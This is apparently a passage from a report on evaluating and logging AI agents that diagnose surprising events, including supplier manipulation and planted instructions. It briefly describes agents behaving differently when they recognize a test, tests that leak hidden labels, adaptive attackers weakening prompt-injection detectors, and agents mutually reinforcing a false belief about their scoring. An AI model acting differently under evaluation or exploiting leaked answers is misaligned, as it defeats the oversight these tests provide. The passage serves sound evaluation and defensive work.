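An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The developer can still score its actions as if the company were real, as in training. Basing some episodes on surprises from the company's own records also helps. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) includes a scale for rating whether a changed condition could plausibly arise in real use or is mainly an evaluator's trick.

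The test may also reveal the answer. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) warns of tools that write the hidden label into a field the agent can read. For instance, a simulated bank might name an account "attacker_2". To find subtler clues, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict the cause from everything the agent sees before its first check. If the classifier does better than chance, the episodes aren't properly matched.

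Real attackers will adapt to the agent's defences. Liu used only the fixed attacks in public benchmarks and points out that someone targeting a particular detector would do better. If adaptation halved the example agent's detection rate to 45%, only 8% of its accusations in deployment would be correct. The developer should invite people who know the agent's checks to attack it. *LEGION* (2026), a test of security investigations, disguises attacks as normal activity and lets testers adjust the attacks' sophistication.

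Tests of world change also go out of date. Tony Hoare's death in March 2026 can test a model whose training data ended before then, but not one trained on data that reports it. Before each test, the developer should ask the new model about the events with its tools turned off and drop any event it can already report. Tests that use invented suppliers avoid this problem until the test itself enters the training data. In Liu's study, the detector PIGuard had been trained on 1,116 inputs from the benchmark BIPIA. With false alarms held to 1% on each benchmark, it caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in BIPIA but only 2.1% in another benchmark.

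A language model that scores the answers may share the agent's mistakes. Sun, Bai and Dredze compared GPT-4o's judgements with people's on 50 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model and people scored 0.79, while people scored 0.90 with each other. In some of the disagreements, the model relied on its own knowledge instead of the answer key. A judge with the same outdated knowledge as the agent could therefore accept the agent's errors.

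It is safer to score facts in the simulation, such as who received the money and what probability the agent gave each cause. Mao and colleagues measured damage this way. After the agent finished the certificate task, they simulated 60 connections to the website and counted how many failed.

### What to log in deployment

After deployment, the company often learns the true cause only later, when a supplier complains, a payment bounces or an auditor finds a typing error. It can then score the cause the agent gave, but only if the log records what the agent believed at the time.

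| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The raw observation, its channel and the time | Someone can check whether the agent misread it |
| The old belief, its original source and the date last confirmed | The company can tell an outdated belief from one that was never true |
| The probability of each cause before and after every check | The company can measure calibration |
| The result the agent expected under each cause, and the actual result | The company can see whether the check was useful and whether the agent interpreted it correctly |
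| The action taken | The company can calculate the cost of a mistake |
| The true cause, with the evidence for it and the date | The company can score the attribution |

A belief's source and age need separate entries. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for programming agents, records how well grounded a fact is separately from whether it is still fresh. For example, a signed contract from 2019 is good evidence of an account number, but the number may have changed since then.

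The log should also show which reports are copies of others. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agreement between sources could let falsehoods into a memory that several agents share. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an incident in which agents had no new evidence for a false belief about how their work would be scored, but became more confident of it because they kept confirming it to one another.

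Some of an agent's estimates can be scored during ordinary work. In *ERRAND* (2026), an agent keeps a probability that each stored fact is outdated and updates it whenever a task happens to test the fact. If a payment arrives safely, that result could likewise be used to score the agent's earlier estimate, without a separate investigation.

Cases where the truth comes out without an investigation are a biased sample. A supplier whose payment went to a thief will usually complain, while an honest new supplier that the agent turned away may give up. The company should therefore investigate a random sample of surprises, including those the agent attributed to harmless causes.

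Missed manipulation will still be hard to measure. Suppose the company has 1,000 surprises a month, 1% of them are manipulation, and the agent detects 90% of those. It then misses about one case a month, among some 940 surprises that it didn't report as manipulation. Investigating 100 of these at random would find the missed case in only about one month out of nine, so the company would need years of logs to estimate the detection rate well. It can measure false accusations much sooner, because the agent reports manipulation only about 60 times a month and someone can investigate every report.
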